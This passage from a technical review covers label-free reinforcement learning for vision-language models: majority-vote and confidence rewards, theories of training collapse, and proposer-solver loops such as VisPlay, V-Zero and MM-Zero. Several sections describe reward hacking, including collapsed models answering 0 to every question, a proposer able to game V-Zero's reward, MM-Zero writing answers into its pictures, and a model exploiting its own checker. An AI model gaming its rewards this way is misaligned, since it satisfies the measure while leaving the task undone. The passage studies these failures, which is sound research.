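Their own method rewards each response by how common its answer is, then multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which a frozen copy of the starting model sets by judging the response. The method averaged 37.0 on GeoQA and MMR1 and 37.9 on Geometry3K, which is close to training with true answers. The judge has the same visual ability as the model it judges, though, so it may misread an image in the same way and approve the mistake.

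### TTRV

Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *TTRV*, also reward common answers without choosing a single winner. For a response whose answer makes up a share $p(a_i)$ of the group, the reward is

$$R_i=p(a_i)-0.75\,H,\qquad H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the answers are diverse, so the second term is meant to move the model toward fewer distinct answers.

In the counting example, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and after GRPO rescales them the advantages are again +0.82 and −1.22. The frequency reward produces different advantages from a vote only when there are at least three distinct answers. If eight responses split four, three and one, the second most common answer gets an advantage of −1 under a vote but only −0.26 under the frequency reward, so a correct answer in second place is penalized less.

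The entropy term is the same for every response in a group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. With that term alone, every advantage should be zero, yet Singh and colleagues report gains of 0.2 to 1.5 points on five tests. Either the code does something the formula leaves out, or gains of this size can arise by chance.

The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into multiple-choice questions with four options. Training on 20 unlabelled test images, with 32 responses each, raised the two-billion-parameter InternVL3's score on these questions from 56.0% to 98.3%, but an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 97.7% without this training.

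Most of the improvement probably came from a change in how the model answered. On MME, where each question has two options, the untrained InternVL3 scored 17.0%, far below chance. On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, training raised its score from 25.0% to 48.9%. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *TTRSD* that the same untrained model scores 69.9% on SEED-Bench when the prompt asks it to reason first. Singh and colleagues suspect that their method recovers abilities from pretraining that instruction training had weakened.

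The researchers also tried ordinary majority voting, which lowered the four-billion-parameter InternVL2.5's score on four of five tests, most on science diagrams, where it fell from 51.6% to 47.5%. The full TTRV reward raised all five scores. Random rewards lowered the score on both tests where the researchers tried them, so this model did not improve with just any reward.

### When voting helps

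Majority voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives more often. If a question has two possible answers and each response is independently right with probability $p$, the number of right responses follows a binomial distribution. With ten responses and $p=0.7$, a majority is right about 85% of the time, as Wei and colleagues calculate. With $p=0.3$, this falls to about 5%.

With more possible answers, the correct one doesn't need a majority. It only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, so voting can work even when most responses are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered. Suppose 30% of responses are right and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers. A vote among 64 responses will then nearly always be right. But if 40% of the responses share one wrong answer, the vote will be right only about one time in six, and sampling more responses lowers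 that chance.

Geometry3K may have been the hardest of the three MM-UPT sets because Wei and colleagues used it in multiple-choice form, where wrong answers are limited to a few options. But the sets also differ in many other ways.

Calculation errors often produce different wrong answers, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways. Misreading an image can lead many responses to the same wrong answer. Suppose the model reads the 54° in the triangle problem as 64°. Every response that then reasons correctly will reach $32\sin 64^\circ\approx 28.8$, so better reasoning makes the wrong majority larger. The responses also share the same image vectors, so sampling again gives the model no new information about the image.

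A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) describes the general problem. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters share, and $p(S)$ for the chance that one of them is right under those conditions. As the number of voters grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong})\to P\big(p(S)<\tfrac12\big).$$

Adding more votes averages out independent errors, but it does not help when shared conditions make most of the votes wrong. If the correlation between votes is $\gamma$, the vote shares from $n$ responses are only as stable as those from $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent responses. At $\gamma=0.1$, 64 responses are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten.

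*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) tests three models on the same content in different visual styles. In about 80% of cases, at least one intermediate reading was wrong, although more than half of those cases still ended in the right answer. Voting across styles can remove a misreading that changes with the style, but not one that stays the same.

Using a different model's majority answer may not help either. In *Co-RL* (2026), each model learns from another model's majority answer, which should help if the two make different mistakes. But *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes questions on which three separately trained models were all confidently wrong and barely responded to changes in the image. It found only 11 such questions across three test sets, which is enough to show that models can share visual errors but not that they often do.

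Some text-only work tries to make the vote stricter. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and marking some answers as probably wrong. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rounds of voting to avoid popular but wrong answers. Requiring strong agreement is a poor safeguard against the 64° misreading, because that error can produce a large majority.

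### Voting over several views: TTRSD

Wang and colleagues try to make the visual errors differ. Their method, TTRSD, shows the model the original image, a central crop that keeps 85% of the width and height, and a copy shrunk to 70% of its size. The model writes 16 responses for each view, which gives 48 votes. It then writes 16 more responses to the original image, and the reward for each depends on the share of the 48 votes its answer received. Training updates the model using only the 20% of tokens whose probabilities change most when the image is blanked out.

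Combining the views made the majority answer correct more often. On MathVision, it was correct 12.4% of the time with the original image and 22.2% with all three views. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, the figure rose from 33.9% to 36.2%. If combining the views also tripled the number of responses, some of this gain may come from the extra responses.

The researchers trained three models on 20 unlabelled questions at a time and tested them on other questions. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests.

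| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | TTRV | TTRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 42.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.0 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 46.3 |

Training with ordinary voting lowered scores in all three cases, though the drop was large only for the eight-billion-parameter model. Its LogicVista score fell from 32.4% to 8.5%, which is so low for a multiple-choice test that many of its answers were probably unreadable.

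The extra views account for only part of TTRSD's advantage. InternVL3-2B's accuracy on LogicVista was 23.5% with neither change, 31.2% with the extra views alone, 37.9% with the selected tokens alone, and 39.3% with both. On MathVista, the two changes worked much better together than separately.

Cropping and shrinking also can't correct every misreading. A small label may become harder to read in the shrunken copy, and a crop can cut off the relevant part of the diagram. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their pseudo-labels become unreliable when all the views lead to the same error. Even with three views, the majority answer was wrong on more than three quarters of the MathVision questions, yet all three models improved on that test by 4.1 to 8.7 points.

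## Why self-agreement stops helping

In long training runs on text, majority voting has repeatedly raised accuracy for a few hundred steps and then lowered it, sometimes to almost zero, while the reward kept rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the gain and the loss to sharpening, in which the model puts more probability on answers it already favoured. The paper argues that sharpening happens with every intrinsic reward, meaning one computed only from the model's own outputs or confidence.

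### How a small lead grows

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a question. The training objective is the vote reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model as it was before the update. If one update reached the best possible balance between the two terms, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each ideal update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta=1$. An answer that the model gives 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. Two ideal updates raise the odds to 4.1 and then 11.1, so the probability rises to 80% and then 92%. The formula is the same whether or not the answer is right, so accuracy on the question rises to 92% if it is right but falls to 8% if it is wrong and the correct answer had the other 40%.

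He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if this continues. The model then gives only responses that end in its first majority answer, in the same proportions to one another as before training. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. The proof needs slightly more than that: each update must cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one, because otherwise the increases could shrink so fast that $p$ stalls below 1. If every update is ideal, the remaining probability $1-p$ eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ each time, but a real gradient step covers only part of that distance. (*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that a vote reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1.)

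To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The most common answer to each problem began with 7% to 15% of the responses. After 50 steps it had between 98.5% and 99.8%, and no other answer ever overtook it. Most of their other experiments used eight responses per question. An answer with a 7% share will often lose a vote that small, so the first assumption is much less likely to hold in those experiments.

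The theorem also measures drift from the latest model, while GRPO usually measures it from the model before any reinforcement learning. With that fixed reference and $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 60% probability would rise to 80% and stay there. The fixed reference gives little protection in practice, because developers choose much smaller values of $\beta$. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the same formula gives a final probability of almost 100%.

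### Rewarding confidence directly

Some methods replace majority voting with a reward based on the model's confidence in its own output. He et al. tuned four such rewards and majority voting separately, then used each to train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns more | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
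| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the predictions | Repetition |

With the probability reward, confidence leads to sharpening. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a question, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $\beta=1$, an ideal update multiplies the first by $e^{0.6}$ and the second by $e^{0.4}$. After rescaling, the first response has a probability of 65%, and after another update it has 71%. The shift is slower than with a vote, because the less likely response also gets some reward. But the more likely response's reward grows with its probability, so the gap keeps widening.

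The general argument for these rewards is a proof sketch. It requires that a more probable response always earn a higher reward, which isn't strictly true of all of them. He et al. concede that a very improbable response can score well on self-certainty, and they treat that reward separately. The same can happen with the two entropy rewards because they average over tokens. A long response that repeats itself can have a tiny total probability and still score well, since each repetition is easy to predict.

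These details explain the failures in the table. The probability reward is a product of token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it, which favours short responses. The entropy rewards are averages that predictable padding raises, which favours repetition. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, not the wording, which probably helps explain why it lasted longer.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

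In their main comparison, He and colleagues trained the same small Qwen3 model twice, once with rewards based on votes and once with rewards based on true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first did as well as the other or slightly better. Later its accuracy fell, and a smaller share of its individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given, while the reward from voting kept rising.

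Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had seen the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* On the same 17,000 problems, accuracy on held-out tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then dropped. At its peak, voting achieved about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. They point out that a model can maximize the vote reward by giving the same answer to every question, because all the responses then agree and every reward is 1. GRPO can't undo this, because unanimous groups produce no update.

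Collapsed models come close to this solution. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of voting on science questions. One question asks how to make a sucrose solution of a certain concentration. The model correctly works out that 68.4 grams of sucrose are needed, then gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derives the right formula but again answers 0.

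*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that voting mainly damaged the boxed answer. The reasoning stayed largely structured, and scores on tests of coding and general knowledge were similar before and after the collapse. But the reasoning does not always survive. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text before its stock answer.

Better settings delay the collapse. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the drift penalty and the number of responses per question. When they split each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. A drift penalty with $\beta=0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Sampling more responses per question brought the collapse sooner, even though more votes should make the labels more accurate. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within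 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the problems with eight. With the most stable combination of settings, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

They conclude that the limit is fundamental, not a matter of engineering. The tuning supports this for one small model, though an untried setting might still work. A developer can also keep the gain by stopping training early, as Shafayat and colleagues suggest, but they use a small set of labelled questions to choose when to stop.

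### From one problem to thousands

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, each in its own run, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, training never changed whether that answer was right, and the model only became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

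Training on one problem could still affect the model's answers to others. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the most rewarded response was mostly wrong. In every case, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Becoming more decisive apparently helped on those two problems, even though it reinforced errors on the six.

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. The researchers trained on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

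Even wrong majority votes did little harm when the training set was small. One run used 32 problems on which the model strongly favoured a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but scores on two competition tests had gone up. Training on the 40 questions of one of those tests was also stable. This may be why papers on methods such as TTRL, which train on a small set of test questions, often report gains and no collapse.

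He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But all the runs had the same number of updates, so it is unclear why more problems moved the model further.

### Why accuracy can fall to almost zero

Sharpening can't explain the collapse if it acts on each question separately. Suppose a model's majority answer is correct on 40% of the training questions. If training makes all of the model's responses to each question match its initial majority answer, accuracy ends at 40%, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single responses at the start. Accuracy falls on some questions, but the model still answers every question with a correct initial majority correctly, so overall accuracy can't approach zero.

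A trained model can also exceed the accuracy of the majority vote, as the TTRL results showed. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% with single responses after TTRL, while a vote among 1,024 responses from the untrained model reached 50.8%. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for the vote. They label these as results on the 2024 AIME problems, but the larger model's score is far above the one Zuo and colleagues reported for those problems, so the numbers may belong to another test. Whether accuracy ends up above or below the majority's, training on one question must be changing the answers to others.

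*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) builds a theory of collapse on this influence. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, and some changes to them push all the answers the same way, for example toward 0. Training on each question adds to such a shared tendency, whereas anything specific to one question is trained only when that question comes up.

Ding's simplest model has $N$ questions with two possible answers each. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to question $i$, and let

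$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to question $i$ alone, $v$ is shared by all the questions, and the coupling $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. With three votes per question, an update pushes a question's log-odds on average in proportion to

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The push is zero at $p=0.5$. It favours whichever answer is ahead, and it fades again as the model becomes certain. Training on all $N$ questions then gives

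$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline F$ is the average push over all the questions. The first term is the question's own sharpening, which slows down as $N$ grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term comes from the shared parameter and doesn't slow down.

If half the questions lean each way, the pushes cancel and $\overline F$ is zero. Random sampling soon tips the balance a little, say toward the first answer. While most questions are undecided, with probabilities between 21% and 79%, this tilt makes $\overline F$ larger in the same direction, so the tilt grows. Once most questions have moved outside that range, the tilt shrinks. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the tilt has more time to grow. If it becomes large enough, it flips the questions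 that leaned the other way, and the model gives the same answer to every question.

The critical number of questions, above which this happens, is approximately

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, $a$ is the log-odds with which each question starts out favouring its preferred answer, and $F^*\approx0.096$ is the largest value that $F$ can take. Take a coupling of 0.3, an initial confidence of 0.5 and seed noise of 0.01. Log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of 62%, which gives $F(a)\approx0.058$ and $\ln(F^*/F(a))\approx0.514$. The result is

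$$N_c\approx\frac{4.61}{0.09\times0.514}\approx100.$$

A coupling of 0.1 would raise this to about 900. If every question starts above 79%, the simple model never collapses, however many questions there are.

The formula predicts how the threshold changes better than it predicts the exact value. In Ding's simulations with a coupling of 0.28, the threshold was about 60 questions, while the formula with seed noise of 0.01 gives about 114. But the threshold did fall roughly with the square of the coupling. In collapsed runs, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question got the same answer, which was right for half of them. With $M$ equally common answers, accuracy falls to $1/M$. In ordinary mathematics almost no two problems share an answer, so collapse brings accuracy close to zero.

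### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the theory on small Transformers that had to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. An ordinary network became more likely to collapse as the number of training questions grew. A second design took the network's normal output and subtracted its output for the same six digits with their halves swapped, which cancelled any shift common to both outputs. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in these small networks.

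The theory is much weaker at predicting which runs will fail. Predictions based on the untrained networks were right 71% of the time, but always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. One network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared tilt, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The influence between questions changes during training, which explains some of the errors but not the ones for that network. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

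An extreme run by He and colleagues also suggests that accuracy can fall to zero in more than one way. They generated eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, voted once, and then made 1,024 updates with those same rewards. Accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. The labels were fixed, so they could not move with the model toward a shared answer, as the feedback in Ding's theory requires. Making that many updates on old responses may damage a model even without this feedback.

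Ding's theory and the sharpening theorem both suggest that keeping the answers varied could prevent collapse. Ding tried rewarding a balanced mix of answers across questions. The small Transformer stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies variety among the responses to a single question. One way to maintain that variety is to give rare answers a bonus. For a group of $G$ responses in which one answer leads, Hwang and Hwang calculate that the bonus prevents collapse if its coefficient is above $1/\log(G-1)$, or about 0.37 for 16 responses. This threshold applies if the bonus enters the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it enters afterwards, the coefficient must be two to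 three times as large.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, such a bonus prevented collapse. It raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1 compared with ordinary voting. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. Such exploration can therefore keep a correct answer among the samples but can't make that answer more probable than a wrong majority answer.

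### Collapse as a measurement

Models differ widely in how long they can train on rewards from voting before they collapse. In one comparison by He and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. For another 1.5B model, which had been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end of training.

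The researchers used this to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their Model Collapse Step is the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards match the true rewards. By then, nearly every response agrees with a majority that is wrong. Across seven models from three families, a later collapse correlated with a larger gain on the 2024 AIME problems from training with true answers. The collapse step predicted that gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

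The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 training steps, under settings chosen to make collapse happen quickly. The test used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers.

This test compares each reward with the true one, so it needs an answer key, although He and colleagues say it does not. A version without labels would have to use another sign, such as the vote reward reaching 1. The ranking also rests on only seven models. In a separate comparison of two Qwen3 models and two Llama-based models, the smaller model in each pair lasted longer before collapsing. A late collapse may therefore partly reflect a model's size rather than how much it could learn.

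### Checking an answer instead of agreeing with it

Another approach is to have the model check its own answers. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 22 as $3\times5+7$. Finding an expression can take many attempts, but checking one is quick. After the model wrote an expression, it was prompted again to judge whether the expression used each number once and equalled the target, and this judgment was used as the reward.

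Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 puzzles, both did better with self-verification than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as if the model had started to exploit its own checker, but they then recovered. The true success rate rose throughout. The instruct version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model started above 60% and ended above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them.

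This is encouraging, but the comparison favors self-verification. Trajectory-level entropy was one of the rewards that failed by repetition, and majority voting, which lasted longer, was not tested. He and colleagues also describe self-verification as an external reward, although the model judges its own answers. Self-verification is more reliable than a vote because arithmetic is easy to check. That advantage mostly disappears when the error is in reading a picture. If a model reads 54° as 64°, checking the answer means reading the same label again, whereas a program that drew the diagram would have the correct angle stored.

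### Does this happen with images?

All of these collapse experiments used text models or small networks without images. The multimodal evidence shows answers becoming less varied, but no clear fall to near zero.

Wu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with majority voting on the MMR1 questions, and its entropy fell sharply. On two visual mathematics tests, average pass@10 fell from 0.57 before training to 0.48 after training with votes and 0.53 after training with true answers. Such a loss of variety is expected from sharpening. Ordinary accuracy still rose slightly. Voting also raised MathVision accuracy for several other models, including InternVL3-8B (from 20.8% to 22.8%) and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL (from 38.6% to 40.2%).

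*First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025), a version of the MM-UPT paper, shows the vote reward rising and entropy falling while average accuracy climbs. This matches the early half of the pattern seen in text-only models.

These training sets have about 2,000 to 8,000 questions, far more than the 512 at which the small Qwen3 model collapsed. The threshold evidently depends on the model and the training. Wu and colleagues started from instruct models and used a drift penalty of 0.01, while the Qwen3 runs started from a base model and by default had no penalty. Either difference, or shorter training, might have delayed a collapse.

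The closest result to a multimodal collapse is InternVL3-8B's steep fall on LogicVista in the TTRSD comparison, though unreadable answers may explain it. That model trained on only 20 questions at a time, which should be safe if small sets prevent collapse. Even for text, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question of when label-free training works "unsettled". For images, a first step would be to repeat the experiment with 32 to 16,384 problems on a multimodal model, keeping the number of steps fixed.

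## Models that write their own questions

Majority voting removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to write the questions, and most photographs come without any. In a proposer–solver loop, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes questions about an unlabelled image, and another copy, the solver, answers them. The solver's answers determine the rewards for both copies.

### How the loop works

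In *VisPlay*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained three instruct models this way on about 47,000 web images, including charts, medical images, textbook pages and driving simulations. They took the images from an existing training set but did not use its questions and answers.

Each round begins with the proposer. It writes several questions about one image, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each question several times. Let $c$ be the share of answers that match the most common one. The question then earns

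$$r=\max\Big(0,\ 1-|2c-1|-\lambda\frac{|C|}{G}\Big).$$

The part $1-|2c-1|$ peaks when half the answers agree and falls to zero when all of them do. $G$ is the number of questions the proposer wrote about the image, and $|C|$ is the number of those worded much like this one. Repetition lowers the reward, and the constant $\lambda$ sets by how much. GRPO compares the questions about an image with one another, just as it normally compares responses to a question.

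Next, the proposer is held fixed while the solver trains. The proposer writes a new batch of questions, and the solver votes on each. The solver then trains with GRPO on only the questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75, using the majority answer as the pseudo-label. Because the solver is now stronger, the proposer must write harder questions in the next round to get the same reward.

### Unsure solvers give unreliable labels

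A solver trained with GRPO learns most from questions it gets right half the time, but this assumes that the correct answers are known. When they aren't, an even split among the solver's answers also makes any label taken from them uncertain.

Suppose half of the solver's answers to the triangle problem are 25.9 and the rest are scattered arithmetic mistakes. The vote easily picks the right label. If the other half are instead all 28.8, which comes from misreading the angle, the vote is equally likely to pick either answer. In both cases $c$ is about 0.5, so the proposer earns the highest reward. A vague question with two defensible answers also earns the highest reward.

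If vote shares were perfectly calibrated, an answer with 50% of the votes would be right half the time, and VisPlay's reward would be highest for questions whose labels are wrong half the time. After each round, He and colleagues had the proposer write questions about the same 200 images and used another model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate how many majority answers were correct. The estimate stayed above 50% but fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%. The solver still went from 39.0% to 49.0% on the first round's questions, so training evidently improved it despite many wrong labels.

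### VisPlay, EvoLMM and V-Zero

*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) rewards the solver for agreement among its answers instead of using a single label. The solver answers each question five times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the five that match it, raised to the power 0.7. The proposer's reward depends on the entropy of the answers and is highest when the entropy is 0.9. With natural logarithms, a question earns 0.99 if three answers agree and the other two differ from each other, 0.81 if the answers split three to two, and only 0.04 if all five agree. This slightly favours scattered errors, the safer kind of disagreement, over two competing answers. The solver trains at every step and the proposer at every fifth.

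The solver also loses reward for writing more than six words before its answer. Under the published formula, the reward reaches zero at 66 words, so this training is very unlikely to teach long reasoning.

*V-Zero* has the proposer write four-option questions, each with a quick answer. The solver then reasons through each question ten times. If the solver's majority answer matches the quick one, the proposer earns $\min(c,1-c)$, which again peaks at an even split. If the two differ, it earns $0.5c$, so the reward rises with agreement among the solver's answers. This aims to find questions where reasoning corrects a first impression, and it partly removes the conflict between difficulty and label quality.

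However, the proposer could exploit this by asking a trivial question and giving a wrong quick answer. The solver would choose the right option every time, and the proposer would earn the maximum reward of 0.5. The paper argues that its design prevents reward hacking because trivial questions make the two answers match, but that holds only while the proposer tries to answer correctly. A larger model did rate the questions as harder after training (from 0.52 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the proposer apparently didn't do this much.

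All three systems trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The scores are averages over each paper's own choice of tests, so only the changes in score are roughly comparable between papers.

| System | What the solver's reward depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | Matching the majority answer | 40.4 | 48.6 |
| EvoLMM | Share of answers that agree | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| V-Zero | Matching the majority option | 49.9 | 51.9 |

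Much of VisPlay's large gain may come from clearer answers rather than better reasoning. Its model improved from 23.1% to 38.3% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, most with four options. But the same model scored 54.7% before any training in the V-Zero experiments. VisPlay's three-billion-parameter version improved from 32.8% to 90.5% on HallusionBench's yes-or-no questions, so it also started with a low score, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

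He and colleagues also trained on the questions and answers they had set aside, which gave averages of 47.1 for the three-billion-parameter model and 50.7 for the seven-billion-parameter model, compared with VisPlay's 47.3 and 48.6. Without HallusionBench, training on the labelled data scored higher by about two points for the smaller model and five for the larger. For the third model, MiMo-VL-7B, the reported average rises from 43.6 to 45.7, but a plain average of the seven listed scores falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

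In EvoLMM, Thawakar and colleagues found that majority voting slightly lowered the average, while rewarding the share of agreement raised it by 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues found that voting worked better with existing questions. It raised the average on two visual mathematics tests from 22.7 to 24.5, while rewarding the share alone raised it only to 22.9. EvoLMM's gain also depended on training adapters, which are small added sets of weights. Updating the whole model left the average unchanged.

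The EvoLMM paper also reports gains for three other models, from the InternVL, Gemma and Llama families. All three gain exactly 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU. Separate training runs on such different models would almost never agree this closely, so these results deserve little weight without an explanation.

V-Zero's gain is smaller, but it scored about a point higher than training on human questions and answers for the same images, which gave 50.8. With the proposer frozen, the average on general tests fell from 59.3 to 58.7, while the full method raised it to 61.9. One reason is that the untrained proposer followed the required format only 65% of the time. At three billion parameters, the gain was just 0.7 points after one round and 0.6 after two.

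### MM-Zero draws the pictures too

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) also removes the image collection. It uses three copies of one model, called the proposer, the coder and the solver. The proposer describes a picture in words and writes an easy question with its answer, plus a hard question. The coder turns the description into SVG, a text format for drawings, which ordinary software renders as a picture. If the solver can answer the easy question from the picture, the picture probably matches the description. The solver then trains on the hard question, with a majority vote as the label.

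Over three rounds, the average score on ten tests rose from 50.7 to 54.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 50.2 to 53.4 for the four-billion-parameter version. Two more rounds brought the larger model to 54.5. The smaller model started at a disadvantage because only about 40% of its drawings rendered, compared with 70% of the larger model's.

The proposer's reward is the solver's success on the easy question, capped at 0.5, plus $\min(c,1-c)$ for the hard one. When Li and colleagues removed the cap, the model increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures as text, and the final average was 52.3. Without a penalty for repeating the same kind of picture, the model increasingly produced types that are easy to draw, such as histograms. Practising on this narrower set lowered the average to 49.4, below where it started, and lowered accuracy on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, from 76.6% to 68.8%.

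The SVG code behind each MM-Zero picture specifies every bar and label, so a program could compute the correct answer to many of the questions. Surprisingly, MM-Zero still uses the solver's votes to decide which answers to train on.

### Asking the model to check its work

Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, found that when nothing checked the questions in their loop, the share that were both valid and correctly labelled eventually fell below 10%. They added a supervisor, which is the current solver with a different prompt, to judge whether each question is clear and answerable from the image and whether the majority answer is right. Questions that fail don't enter the solver's training set.

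They also swapped the roles every five steps instead of every 20, and gave a bonus for questions on neglected skills. The table shows the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's average score over seven tests, which began at 48.2.

| Version | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long phases, no supervisor | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Short phases, no supervisor | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Short phases, supervisor | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
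| The same, with skill bonus | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Faster feedback helps at first, but without the supervisor it also lets the proposer find bad questions sooner. The supervisor prevents the later decline even though it has the same weights as the solver. A model can probably recognize a meaningless question fairly easily, even when it can't read the picture reliably. However, it can still confirm its own misreadings.

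The proposer can also earn a good reward for a bad question. Validity adds only 0.2 to the reward, so an invalid question that splits the votes evenly earns as much as a valid one with 70% agreement.

Wu and colleagues use a frozen judge to adjust the reward for agreement. With their published settings, the formula multiplies that reward by 0.94 to 1.03, a much narrower range than the nominal 0.8 to 1.2. Among eight responses, this adjustment can break a tie or rank responses that share an answer, but it can never make a less common answer earn more than the majority answer.

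The judge still made a large difference: adding it to the agreement reward raised the average on the two mathematics tests from 22.9 to 26.9. This is possibly because, when all eight answers agree, the rewards differ only by the judge's small factor, and GRPO enlarges that difference when it divides by the standard deviation. If so, the judge does more to train the model to prefer better-argued responses than to correct wrong labels.

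### VQS computes the answer

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a calculation. In its method, VQS, the model first turns an image into a structured record called a parse. For a photograph, the parse lists objects with their attributes, positions and relations. For a chart it lists the values, for a diagram the labelled parts and arrows, and for an infographic the entries with their numbers. Fixed programs then write questions from the parse and compute the answers.

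One infographic gave a parse with the entries China, 1,334, and U.S., 340. A program filled in the template "How much higher is ⟨a⟩ than ⟨b⟩?" and subtracted the two numbers to get 994. The model reworded the question slightly, without changing the answer. The question then had to pass three checks:

- The model reads each fact behind the answer from the image again, one at a time. Here it found 1,334 and 340.
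- The model guesses the answer four times without the image. If more than half the guesses are right, VQS drops the question. Here none were, and one was "10000000".
- The solver answers eight times with the image. VQS keeps the question only if some answers match the computed one and others don't.

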